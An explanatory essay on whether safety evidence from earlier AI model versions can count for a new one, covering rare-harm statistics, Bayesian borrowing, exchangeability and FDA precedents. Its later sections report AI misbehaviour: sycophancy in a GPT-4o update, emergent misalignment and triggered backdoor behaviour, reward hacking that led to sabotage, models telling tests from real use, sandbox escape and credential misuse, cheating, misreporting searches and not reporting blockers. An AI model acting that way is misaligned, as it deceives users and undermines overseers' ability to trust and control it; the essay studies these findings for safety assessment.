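# Sharing safety evidence between successive AI model versions: hierarchical models, class warnings and regulatory precedents

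## Why a new version has little safety evidence of its own

AI companies often replace their models. Each release is a *version*, one fixed model with its own behaviour, even if it keeps the previous release's name. Versions connected by descent, through shared weights, training data or training methods, form a *lineage*, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude models. On release day, the newest version in a lineage has the least safety evidence of its own, because most evidence about harm in real use comes from its predecessors. Whether that earlier evidence may count for the new version, and how much, is partly a statistical question and partly a regulatory one. Statisticians call it *borrowing* when data from other versions or products influence the estimate for the one under study. For decades, regulators of medical devices, drugs and vaccines have had to decide when to allow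 it.

### Rare harms need many observations

Suppose a harm turns up in a fraction p of conversations, and a tester has read n independent conversations without seeing it once. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

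By the *rule of three*, a tester needs about 30,000 observations with no events to show at 95% confidence that a rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one event occurs, the tester needs roughly 47,000 observations.

The rule comes from medicine. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) credits it to papers by Louis in 1981 and by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations. A complication that has not happened yet may still happen, and 3/n is the highest plausible rate after n operations without one.

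3/n is therefore a pessimistic upper limit. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes the confusion that results when people treat it as an estimate and use it to compare two options. The same confusion can easily arise with AI versions. For example, a predecessor might have a measured rate of 1 in 10,000, while its successor has had no events in 3,000 conversations. The successor's upper limit is 1 in 1,000, which looks ten times worse, but the difference reflects only how few of its conversations have been observed.

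The trials also have to be independent. Thirty thousand conversations generated from fifty prompt templates contain much less information than 30,000 conversations with different people.

Recruiting 30,000 patients is daunting, but running 30,000 test conversations with a chatbot may take only an afternoon of computing. A new AI version therefore need not lack evidence about a known harm that appears in ordinary chat once in 10,000 conversations. Evidence is scarce for rarer harms, for harms nobody has thought to look for, and for long tasks that are expensive to run and check.

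For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI searched about 700,000 sampled items of ChatGPT traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour after the release of GPT-5.4. If none of those items showed a given misbehaviour, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate near 1 in 233,000. The team's threshold was about 1 in 35,000, almost seven times weaker, because finding an unknown failure takes more data than counting a known one. They assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only once it had appeared ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new kinds at once.

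Tests can miss rarer failures entirely. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of a million, and ruling out a rate that high would take 30 million conversations without a failure. Over a billion conversations, it would happen about a hundred times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can give safe answers throughout a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information somewhere in billions of requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) likewise found harmful outputs that are rare for a "safe" model but would occur at the scale of deployment.

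Some methods reduce the number of samples a tester needs. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the most dangerous queries in a test to as many as a thousand times more queries. Angell and colleagues build a deliberately unsafe variant of the model to help estimate how often the original misbehaves, which requires access to the original's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method that works without that access, and reports estimates of how often prompts trigger severe resource consumption in ten open-weight and two frontier models. With all of these methods, the tester still has to repeat the process for the next version.

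### A release resets the count

If nothing carries over from the predecessor, n goes back to zero on the day of release and has little time to grow before the next version comes out. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026) and GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later, on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 in February, April and May of the same year, according to the newsletter writer prosperinai in *AI Releases Are Accelerating...Even More?*.

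Old versions also disappear. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists Claude Opus 4.1, which carries the date 5 August 2025 in its name, as retired on 5 August 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got fourteen months. A harm that needs a year of steady use to show itself would barely have time to appear before the version was gone. Retirement has a second cost, which Anthropic acknowledges: researchers lose access to the model for comparative studies. An outsider who designs a better test next year cannot run it on last year's version, so the old record stays as it was, with whatever gaps it had. (Anthropic keeps the weights and hopes to make past models available again.)

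Outside testers don't make up for this lack of evidence before release either. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the access periods that developers and testers have disclosed. Miclchen used an AI model for the search and spot-checked the results. The evaluation group METR spent three weeks on GPT-5 in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it wanted to take significant time to develop. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks. Many developers disclose no duration, so the listed periods may not be typical. But testers also complained of short access periods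 to Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), and some said they now get days where they used to get weeks. Testers often share a single connection with a cap on its use, which directly limits the number of tests they can run (n).

Developers sometimes slow a release to add safety testing. Axios reported that OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra after determining that the model's hacking ability could reach the "critical" level in the company's own rules.

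### What the predecessor leaves behind

The older record is a mixture, and its parts differ in what they can support.

Developers can run the same tests on each version, so pre-release test results are the easiest evidence to compare and the least necessary to borrow from earlier versions. But models can tell a test from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled at least 98.9% of the runs from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good score is weak evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use.

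Trials with users come closer to public use. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners", at the request of the US government, and GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations. These users do real work with the models, but a few selected organisations over a short period will not use a model the way the public does.

Incident reports describe actual harm and can reveal kinds of failure that no tester had imagined. But they don't show how often the harm occurs, because forty reports might come from a million conversations or a billion, and an unknown number of people had the same experience and didn't report it.

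Hours of use or counts of conversations supply that denominator, but on their own they measure only exposure. Even a billion conversations are no evidence of safety if nobody has examined them. Calculating a rate of harm requires sampling conversations and applying the same definition of harm throughout. Williams and colleagues did this for about 1.3 million conversations across four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Their rate covers only part of the models' use, because they excluded business customers, developers using the API, and any conversation with an attached file.

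To predict how a new version will behave before release, OpenAI has used a method called *deployment simulation*. It takes conversations that users had with the old version, deletes the last reply and has the new version write it afresh. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI had predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2.

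### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics is a formal way to combine an old record with new data. The *prior* is a probability distribution that describes belief about the unknown rate before the new data arrive. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data under each possible rate. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the *posterior*, the distribution for the rate after the data.

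The US Food and Drug Administration's *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) contains a small example about estimating the rate of a serious adverse event. The prior favours low rates but leaves a probability of 0.38 that the rate is above 0.4. Then one of ten patients has the event. That result is almost ten times as likely if the true rate is 0.1 (a probability of about 0.39) as if it is 0.4 (about 0.04). The posterior probability of a rate above 0.4 therefore drops from 0.38 to about 0.04.

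The choice of prior hardly matters in this example. FDA also shows a flat prior, which assumes every rate is equally likely and so puts the probability of a rate above 0.4 at 0.60. Data from the same ten patients lower that probability to about 0.03, nearly the same as with the other prior.

The prior matters far more when harms are rare. The chance of seeing no harm in 3,000 conversations is 74% if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, and 97% if it is 1 in 100,000. A clean result barely distinguishes the two rates, so the posterior stays close to the prior. For a new AI version, the obvious source of that prior is the previous version.

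FDA describes a chain in which today's posterior becomes tomorrow's prior. This step is fairly natural for a single device followed from its trial into general use, although FDA still asks for a justification that patients before and after approval are comparable. The step between versions is bigger, because the old data concern the old version's rate and the new version's rate may be different. No formula can establish that the two rates are close, so somebody has to judge whether the versions are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the data, nobody has reason to expect one version's rate to be higher or lower than another's.

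### Ignore, merge, or count in part

An analyst with a record from the previous version and a little data on the new one has three options. Suppose the previous version went through 27,000 conversations without a particular harm and the new version has gone through 3,000.

The analyst can ignore the predecessor's data. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 3 in 3,000, or 1 in 1,000. This avoids any error from misjudging how similar the versions are, but it discards nine tenths of the data.

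The analyst can instead merge the two records as if they came from one model. That gives 30,000 clean conversations and lowers the limit tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, without any extra testing. But the new version may be worse than its predecessor. If its true rate were 1 in 2,000, it would still get through 3,000 conversations without an incident 22% of the time. The predecessor's clean record would then lead the analyst to conclude that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, when it is five times that limit.

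The remaining option is to count the old record in part. If each old conversation counted for a third of a new one, the 27,000 would count as 9,000, the total would be 12,000, and the limit would be 1 in 4,000. Partial borrowing is difficult because someone has to choose the fraction, which is arbitrary here, or find a method that sets it. FDA warns against simply pooling patients from earlier studies with those in the current one, and describes statistical models in which the amount borrowed depends on the results. These models borrow a lot when the old and new results agree closely and nothing when they are very different.

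Borrowed evidence can also count against a new version, since a predecessor's bad record is a reason to worry about its successor. An analyst who borrows only favourable evidence will get a biased answer. FDA asks applicants to include unfavourable earlier studies along with the favourable ones.

Regulators have dealt with three versions of this problem. For successive generations of a medical device, the question is how to estimate the new one's rate of harm or success. The FDA accepts evidence from earlier generations because devices mostly act physically and locally, so their effects can be predictable when the changes are minor. For drugs in the same class, the question is when evidence from some members justifies a *class warning*, a single warning on all of them. For influenza vaccines, whose strains manufacturers may change every year, the question is whether a regulator can approve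 the update based on its predecessor's evidence, without a new trial of whether it prevents disease.

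## Judging whether versions are comparable enough to share evidence

To decide whether to ignore the old record, merge it with the new one or count it in part, an analyst must judge whether conversations within a version are exchangeable and whether the versions themselves are.

### Exchangeability at two levels

Observations are exchangeable if reordering them would not change the probability of the results. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, writes the condition as

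p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x_π(1), …, x_π(n))

for every reordering π. Let x be 1 for a conversation with a harm and 0 for one without. If four conversations contain one harm, the sequence 1, 0, 0, 0 must be exactly as probable as 0, 0, 0, 1. Only the count matters.

FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, offers a more practical test. Suppose an analyst sees the outcomes without their labels. The outcomes are exchangeable if seeing them doesn't help the analyst guess which label belongs to which outcome.

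Conversations with a single version can usually be treated as exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter, if the version is fixed and its users don't change much. But a commenter on the blog post *understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) objected that this assumption commits the analyst in advance to ignoring order. Ten harms in the last week of a three-month record then count the same as ten harms spread evenly, although the cluster might mean that users have found a new way to misuse the model, or that the model has changed. For this reason, *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) counts a hosted model as a new version whenever its provider updates it, even if its name stays the same.

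Whether model versions are exchangeable depends on what is known about their true rates of harm. FDA's 2010 guidance gives the example of two past trials with adverse event rates of 0.05 and 0.07. A future trial is exchangeable with them if nobody has information indicating that its rate will fall below, between or above those two. Similarly, if three model versions are exchangeable, each has a one-in-three chance of having the highest rate of harm. An analyst who rejects those odds, believing the newest version is surely better, does not regard the three as exchangeable.

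FDA says that patients in an old study are rarely exchangeable with patients in a new one, even when the studies' rates are exchangeable with each other. Statisticians call this *partial exchangeability*. *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2021) explains that the order of observations still doesn't matter, provided the analyst keeps track of which population each one came from.

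Merging the old and new records assumes that conversations with the old version are exchangeable with conversations with the new one, so the version label carries no information. Partial borrowing assumes only that the versions' rates are exchangeable. If neither assumption holds, even after adjustment, the analyst should leave the old record out.

### What de Finetti's theorem adds

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a judgement about order has a surprisingly large consequence. If an endless sequence of yes-or-no observations is exchangeable, the probability of any particular sequence with k harms in n conversations must take the form

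p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ π(θ) dθ

Here θ is an unknown rate and π(θ) is its prior. The analyst reasons as if someone had picked a rate from the prior and then tossed a coin with that bias n times. If the rates of different versions are exchangeable, the theorem implies that they behave like draws from a common distribution, which is the assumption behind a *hierarchical model*.

Bernardo stresses that the theorem proves a prior distribution exists but doesn't specify it. The theorem also assumes a sequence that could continue forever, while a lineage may have five or ten members. Short sequences can behave differently. If an analyst knows that exactly one of four versions has a flaw, but not which, the four are exchangeable, yet finding the flaw in one shows that the other three don't have it.

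Exchangeability describes what an assessor knows, not how the data came about, so it can apply to AI versions even though engineers build them deliberately rather than drawing them at random. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) explains this with the example of an urn of coloured balls. The urn's contents are fixed, but a person who can't see inside still reasons as if someone had drawn them from a prior.

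Whether versions seem exchangeable depends on what the analyst knows about them, so two honest analysts can disagree about the same versions. Someone who hasn't read the release notes has no reason to expect any version to be better than another, and can easily assert that they are exchangeable. The judgement is therefore only useful if it comes from people who know what changed.

### Neither identical, independent nor merely similar

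Exchangeable versions need not have identical rates. *Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products* (Littlewood and Wright, 1996) gives the example of two versions of telephone switch software. An assessor can be sure that their reliabilities differ and still have no idea which is higher. Treating the two versions as identical gives optimistic results.

When an assessor considers versions exchangeable, finding that one is dangerous ordinarily makes the assessor more worried about the others. The assessor is therefore not treating the versions as independent. If they were independent, there would be no point in borrowing, because the old version's record would provide no evidence about the new one.

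Two versions can be similar without their rates being exchangeable. Suppose a developer adds a filter that blocks 5% of harmful replies and changes nothing else. The two versions' rates of harmful replies are almost equal, but they are not exchangeable, because everyone knows which is lower. The rates of even very different models can be exchangeable if nobody can say which is safer. Because those rates may be far apart, the analyst should borrow little evidence from one model to assess the other.

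Littlewood and Wright define "similar" as this kind of indifference. They found that even a very good record from earlier products could raise confidence in a new product only modestly. Assessors need data on many products to learn how much products differ, but they usually have a lot of data on a few. AI developers are in the same position, with perhaps billions of conversations but only a handful of versions.

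### Three specialists, three questions

FDA's 2010 guidance wants clinicians, engineers and statisticians to contribute to the judgement. Each role has a counterpart for AI models.

Clinicians should be satisfied that the old trials resemble the new one in design and execution, and they should be unable to predict the direction of any difference. For an AI model, similar users should be making similar requests, and both records should use the same definition of harm. A version that moves from paying programmers to the general public fails this test even if its weights are unchanged. FDA's 2026 draft adds the age of the data and changes in medical practice over time. The AI equivalent is what users have learned since, including how to get around a model's refusals.

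Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, note that similarity is easier to defend when a custom-built system, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor, is replaced by another with the same function in the same environment. General-purpose chatbots rarely meet these conditions, because people find new uses for each version.

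Engineers should be satisfied that differences in design or manufacturing will not significantly alter the expected performance, at least for the outcome in question. For AI, this means checking what changed in the weights, training data, training methods and surrounding filters, and whether any of those changes could affect the harm being assessed. Engineers can often calculate how a thicker wire will affect a device, but the effect of a new training run on a rare behaviour is much harder to work out. Not knowing whether the changes will raise or lower the rate of harm is acceptable and supports treating the versions as exchangeable, but it also suggests that their rates could be far apart.

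Outside assessors may see no reason to expect a difference between versions when the developer knows of one. An assessor who relies on exchangeability should therefore ask the developer for a list of changes and whether its staff expect each harm to increase or decrease.

Statisticians have to agree on a suitable model, which for AI versions means deciding what is exchangeable: the raw rates, the rates within each type of conversation, or what remains after removing a known difference.

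### Adjusting for known differences

Model versions that aren't exchangeable may become so after adjustment. In Bernardo's example, patients' responses to a drug are not exchangeable as a whole if the patients differ in dose, sex and ethnic group, but responses from patients who match on all three often are. FDA calls the same idea, applied to studies, *exchangeability conditioned on covariates*, where covariates are recorded characteristics that can affect the outcome.

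Suppose a harm occurs in 1 in 1,000 medical conversations and 1 in 10,000 others, for both the old version and the new one. If medical questions make up 10% of the old version's traffic, its overall rate is 1.9 per 10,000. If they make up 30% of the new version's traffic, its overall rate is 3.7 per 10,000. The new version looks almost twice as dangerous, although the two behave identically. Comparing the two versions on medical conversations alone removes the difference.

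This requires records of individual conversations, or at least counts of harms and conversations for each conversation type. FDA warns that summaries of patients' characteristics may not be enough, because the analyst must then assume that each characteristic had the same effect in the old study as in the new one. For AI, an analyst who knew only that 10% of the old traffic was medical could not tell how many of the harms occurred in medical conversations.

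An analyst also cannot adjust for a change that nobody recorded. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes reusing trial data when developers update a medical model, but warns that shifts in the data could break exchangeability. For example, if the illness becomes less common, an analyst could mistake the drop in cases for an effect of the new model.

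Sometimes the things being tested differ in a known way. FDA's 2026 draft describes a cancer drug that is expected to work better in patients whose tumours carry its molecular target. The effects in patients with and without the target are not exchangeable, because the effect is more likely to be larger in those with it. The analyst can include this known difference in the statistical model and treat only the remaining differences as exchangeable.

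### When versions come in order

Developers release AI versions in sequence and usually intend each to improve on the last. Plain exchangeability ignores this sequence. Under it, all 120 possible safety rankings of five versions are equally likely before any evidence is seen, but anyone who expects steady improvement considers one ranking much more likely than the rest.

Suppose four successive versions had harm rates of 16, 8, 4 and 2 per 10,000. A statistical model that treats the versions as exchangeable and averages their rates on a logarithmic scale would predict about 5.7 per 10,000 for the fifth, before any data on that version were included. If the rates had instead been 2, 4, 8 and 16, the prediction would be the same, because the statistical model ignores order. If each pattern continued, the fifth version's rate would be 1 per 10,000 in the improving lineage and 32 in the worsening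 one, so the prediction would be too high for the first and dangerously low for the second.

A *trend term* puts the order back:

log(rate of version v) = a + b × v + e_v

Here b is the average change from one version to the next, and e_v is how far version v departs from the line. The analyst now has to judge only the departures to be exchangeable. Littlewood and Wright mention this kind of ordering as a possible extension of their simpler approach.

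The trend across versions must be estimated from evidence, because newer models are not reliably safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found that violations became more frequent in four of nine successor models. A slope estimated from four versions is also very uncertain, and applying it to a new version always requires extrapolation.

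With only one predecessor there is no trend to estimate. The analyst can instead use a *bias term*, δ:

log(new rate) = log(old rate) + δ

In its 2026 draft, FDA says that this approach might suit cases where analysts have reliable evidence about the size of a bias, or suspect that there is one. The old record helps more when the analyst knows δ more precisely. If the old rate is known to be 1 in 10,000, but the new one could be three times higher or lower, the old record shows only that the new rate is between about 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 3,300.

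Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old version's distribution as the prior for the new one, without a bias term, is optimistic once test results come in, even when the new version is certainly no worse. Suppose there is an even chance that the old version is harmless and an even chance that it does harm in 1 conversation in 10. The new version is harmless if the old one is, and otherwise does harm in 1 conversation in 1,000. It then completes 100 test conversations without a harm. Using the old version's distribution as the prior puts the chance of harm in the next conversation at about 1 in 380,000, but the correct figure is about 1 in 2,100.

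Under the old version's prior, 100 clean conversations nearly rule out a rate of 1 in 10, so the expected rate falls to about 1 in 380,000. But they are very weak evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000, so with the correct prior the expected rate is about 1 in 2,100, nearly 180 times higher. The improvement made the remaining danger harder to detect, and the old prior counted the test as evidence against a danger that the improvement had already removed.

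### Hard cases

A shared lineage describes how models were built, and it isn't enough on its own to justify judging their rates of harm exchangeable. How closely models are related also varies, since two versions may share all their weights or only a training method.

Two versions may have the same weights but different tools or a different system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* treats any edited prompt or upgraded tool as a new version. Littlewood and Wright likewise take a product together with its environment as the unit of study. If the edit only changes the assistant's greeting, merging the two versions' evidence may be reasonable for most harms. But if a new tool lets the model send email for the first time, its earlier record of sending no damaging emails is no evidence about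 what it will do with that tool.

*Further training on the same base.* The versions share most of what they learned, but the developer usually had a reason for the extra training. If the aim was to reduce flattery, the analyst expects flattery to fall and needs a bias term to account for that. For a harm that the training did not target, the analyst may have no reason to expect a rise rather than a fall, and partial borrowing is reasonable. Merging is hard to justify because the weights have changed.

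When a small model is distilled from a larger one, it is trained to imitate the larger model's outputs. The imitation is likely to be weakest in situations that were rare in the training examples, which may include those that matter most for safety. The difference in size will also probably raise the rates of some harms and lower others. For example, the small model will probably make more factual errors but be less able to write a working cyberattack. If the developer has distilled several generations, the ratio of the small model's harm rate to the large model's may be exchangeable across generations, even though the rates themselves are not.

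When a developer gives a newly pretrained model an old model's name, the shared name is no evidence that the two are comparable. The models share no weights, though they may share data, methods and staff. Partial borrowing of evidence may still be possible, but the relevant comparison is with earlier occasions when the developer trained a model from scratch. Using the differences between minor updates instead would make the lineage look more stable than it is.

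Models from two developers are not a lineage, even if they were trained on similar data, because neither descends from the other. Similar data could give them similar faults, but their safety training and users differ. A harm found in one is a good reason to test the other for it, but these differences make a clean record in one a poor reason to skip testing the other.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) notes that evaluators can often reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of a workflow for a new version. But claims about the model's outputs need new evidence when the model changes materially. The old evidence does not apply by default, even if rapid turnover makes new evidence hard to collect.

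### A checklist for each harm

Two versions can be exchangeable for one harm and not for another, so a single verdict on whether they are comparable is of little use. *A Bayesian Phase I/II basket design with robust information borrowing* (2026) describes a trial design that separates outcomes in this way. It chooses doses in several related subtrials at once and borrows information separately for toxicity and for benefit. It also allows for doubt about exchangeability by mixing three possibilities: the subtrials' parameters are all exchangeable, only some are, or none are. An analyst could use the same kind of mixture when specialists disagree about whether a new AI version is comparable to earlier ones.

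The questions below follow from FDA's two guidances and the cases above. The EU's code of practice has its own criteria for similar models, which serve a legal purpose. The analyst should answer questions 1 to 5 in writing, separately for each harm, before seeing the new version's results.

1. Do both records use the same definition of the harm and detect it equally well? If not, rescore the old conversations. If that is impossible, do not borrow.
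2. Could the old version have caused this harm at all, given its tools and access? If not, do not borrow.
3. Do the users and uses match? If not, adjust with records of individual conversations. If the records don't allow it, do not borrow.
4. Did anything change in the weights, prompts, tools or filters that could affect this harm? If the people who built the new version can show that nothing did, merge.
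5. If something did change, can anyone who knows the details predict whether the rate will rise or fall? If nobody can, borrow in part. If someone can, and there is evidence about the size of the change, add a trend or bias term and borrow in part. If the size is anyone's guess, do not borrow.
6. Once the new results are in, do they fit? FDA suggests measuring the gap between the new version's observed rate and the nearest earlier one, then calculating how often exchangeable versions would produce a gap that large. If the answer is "hardly ever", stop borrowing and find out why. A small gap means little if the harm is rare and the new record is short.

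## How much safety behaviour changes between AI model versions

The hardest questions on the checklist are whether a change to a model could affect a particular harm and, if so, in which direction. Several well-documented cases show that it is risky to answer them from the size of the change.

### Small changes with large effects

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, without changing its name. The company expected a fairly subtle change, but the model became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the effect and began restoring the earlier version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

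OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Engineers combined several adjustments that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data. One adjustment rewarded the model for the kind of reply that users mark with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the combination weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An assessor who checked each change separately could have judged them all safe.

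The new version also generally looked good in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But the new reward signal had trained the model to win something close to user approval, so that approval was a poor check on flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so it had no earlier rate to use in estimating the new version's rate or to compare with it.

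Two months before that update, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) had shown that training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour well beyond that task. Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. On eight selected open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as praise for enslaving humans or dangerous advice, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

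The broad effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the code alone was not enough to cause it. An engineer comparing the two datasets would have found nearly identical code. In another variant, the misaligned answers appeared only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so a test without the trigger would have missed them.

Other groups soon reproduced the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips instead of code. They got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and found the effect in three families of open models, including in a model with only half a billion parameters. Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a few hundred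 harmless training examples could largely reverse the misalignment. Very little training can therefore make a model's behaviour much worse or much better.

These researchers chose their training data to produce bad behaviour, so their results show how far a small change can move a model but give little evidence of how often ordinary releases move that far. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to normal practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks and trained it in environments that Anthropic used for its real models. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious actors. Safety training on chat-style prompts then made it behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved in *agentic* tasks, where a model takes actions as well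 as answering. Its good chat results would have been misleading evidence of how the same model behaved as an agent, and even less reliable evidence of how its successor would behave.

### Neighbouring releases in 2026

The best figures on ordinary releases come from tests of agents in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks a model can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic gives Claude models routine jobs in sandboxes it has deliberately weakened, with something outside that would help finish the job. In more than 1,700 scenarios, Claude Mythos 5 misused outside resources 25.8% of the time, Mythos 5.1 did so 12.7% of the time, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series did so between 0.6% and 1.6% of the time, according to a DoNews report (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*).

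Using Mythos 5's rate to forecast that of Mythos 5.2 would have given a figure at least 16 times too high. That forecast would have overstated the risk, but the next one could understate it. Anthropic suspects that training on respecting boundaries helped the newer models do better, but it has not fully established the cause, so it can't promise that the next version will keep the improvement.

Measured rates of unsafe behaviour depend as much on how testers define the behaviour as on which version they test. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Yet 杨 reports that the newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Their "rate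 of leaving the sandbox" is therefore about 1% if it covers only misuse, 3% if it covers any use and 25% if it covers any attempt. Pooling one version's attempts with another's misuse would produce an error about as large as mistaking Mythos 5 for Mythos 5.2.

Instructions and safeguards also had a very large effect. When Anthropic described the sandbox's limits in the system prompt and told the models to stop and report if they lacked permission, the models reached outside it 68% to 96% less often. With further safeguards added, Mythos 5's rate of misuse fell from 25.8% to 0.1%, lower than the newest models' rates without safeguards. An older version's record in a well-protected deployment is therefore weak evidence about a new version running without the same protection. Anthropic warns against treating any of these percentages as the risk in real use.

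At launch, Anthropic rated Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, based on an automated assessment that covered many kinds of behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute later gave the model a hacking exercise with internet access and with its cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). That is 21% of runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%.

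The two findings are compatible, because an average over many behaviours can stay level while one of them gets much worse. Only testing Opus 4.8 on the same exercise could show whether the two models were alike in this respect. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's safety testing, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It said that incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

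Some other Claude releases also differed greatly from their predecessors. A third-party wiki's *Overview* of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, puts the model's rate of destructive actions at 0.8%, down from 25% two generations earlier. The wiki's *Section 4a* reports that, in tests where models operated a computer through its screen and had a chance to cheat, Mythos Preview cheated 3.8% of the time when told not to, compared with 31.6% for Opus 4.6 and 20.6% for Sonnet 4.6. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as higher than that of previous Sonnet models, though still very low.

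Safety behaviour was relatively stable between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the two models scored about the same on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention something that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. An assessor starting from GPT-6 Astra's rates would therefore need to lower the estimate for unauthorised actions and raise the one for failures of honest reporting.

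Capabilities change more predictably than safety behaviour because they mostly increase, but the version number is a poor guide to how much. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be verified. (Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity.) Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes an exercise on biological threats in which graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The two models used things from outside the sandbox about equally often, but the same lapse may do more damage when a more capable model makes it.

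### What versions inherit

Safety evidence from earlier versions is worth keeping only if some behaviour carries over to later ones. There is good evidence that some traits pass from one model to another, occasionally by routes nobody would think to inspect.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student's rate of naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to over 60%. When the teacher was misaligned, the student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, even after the researchers had removed numbers with unpleasant associations. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

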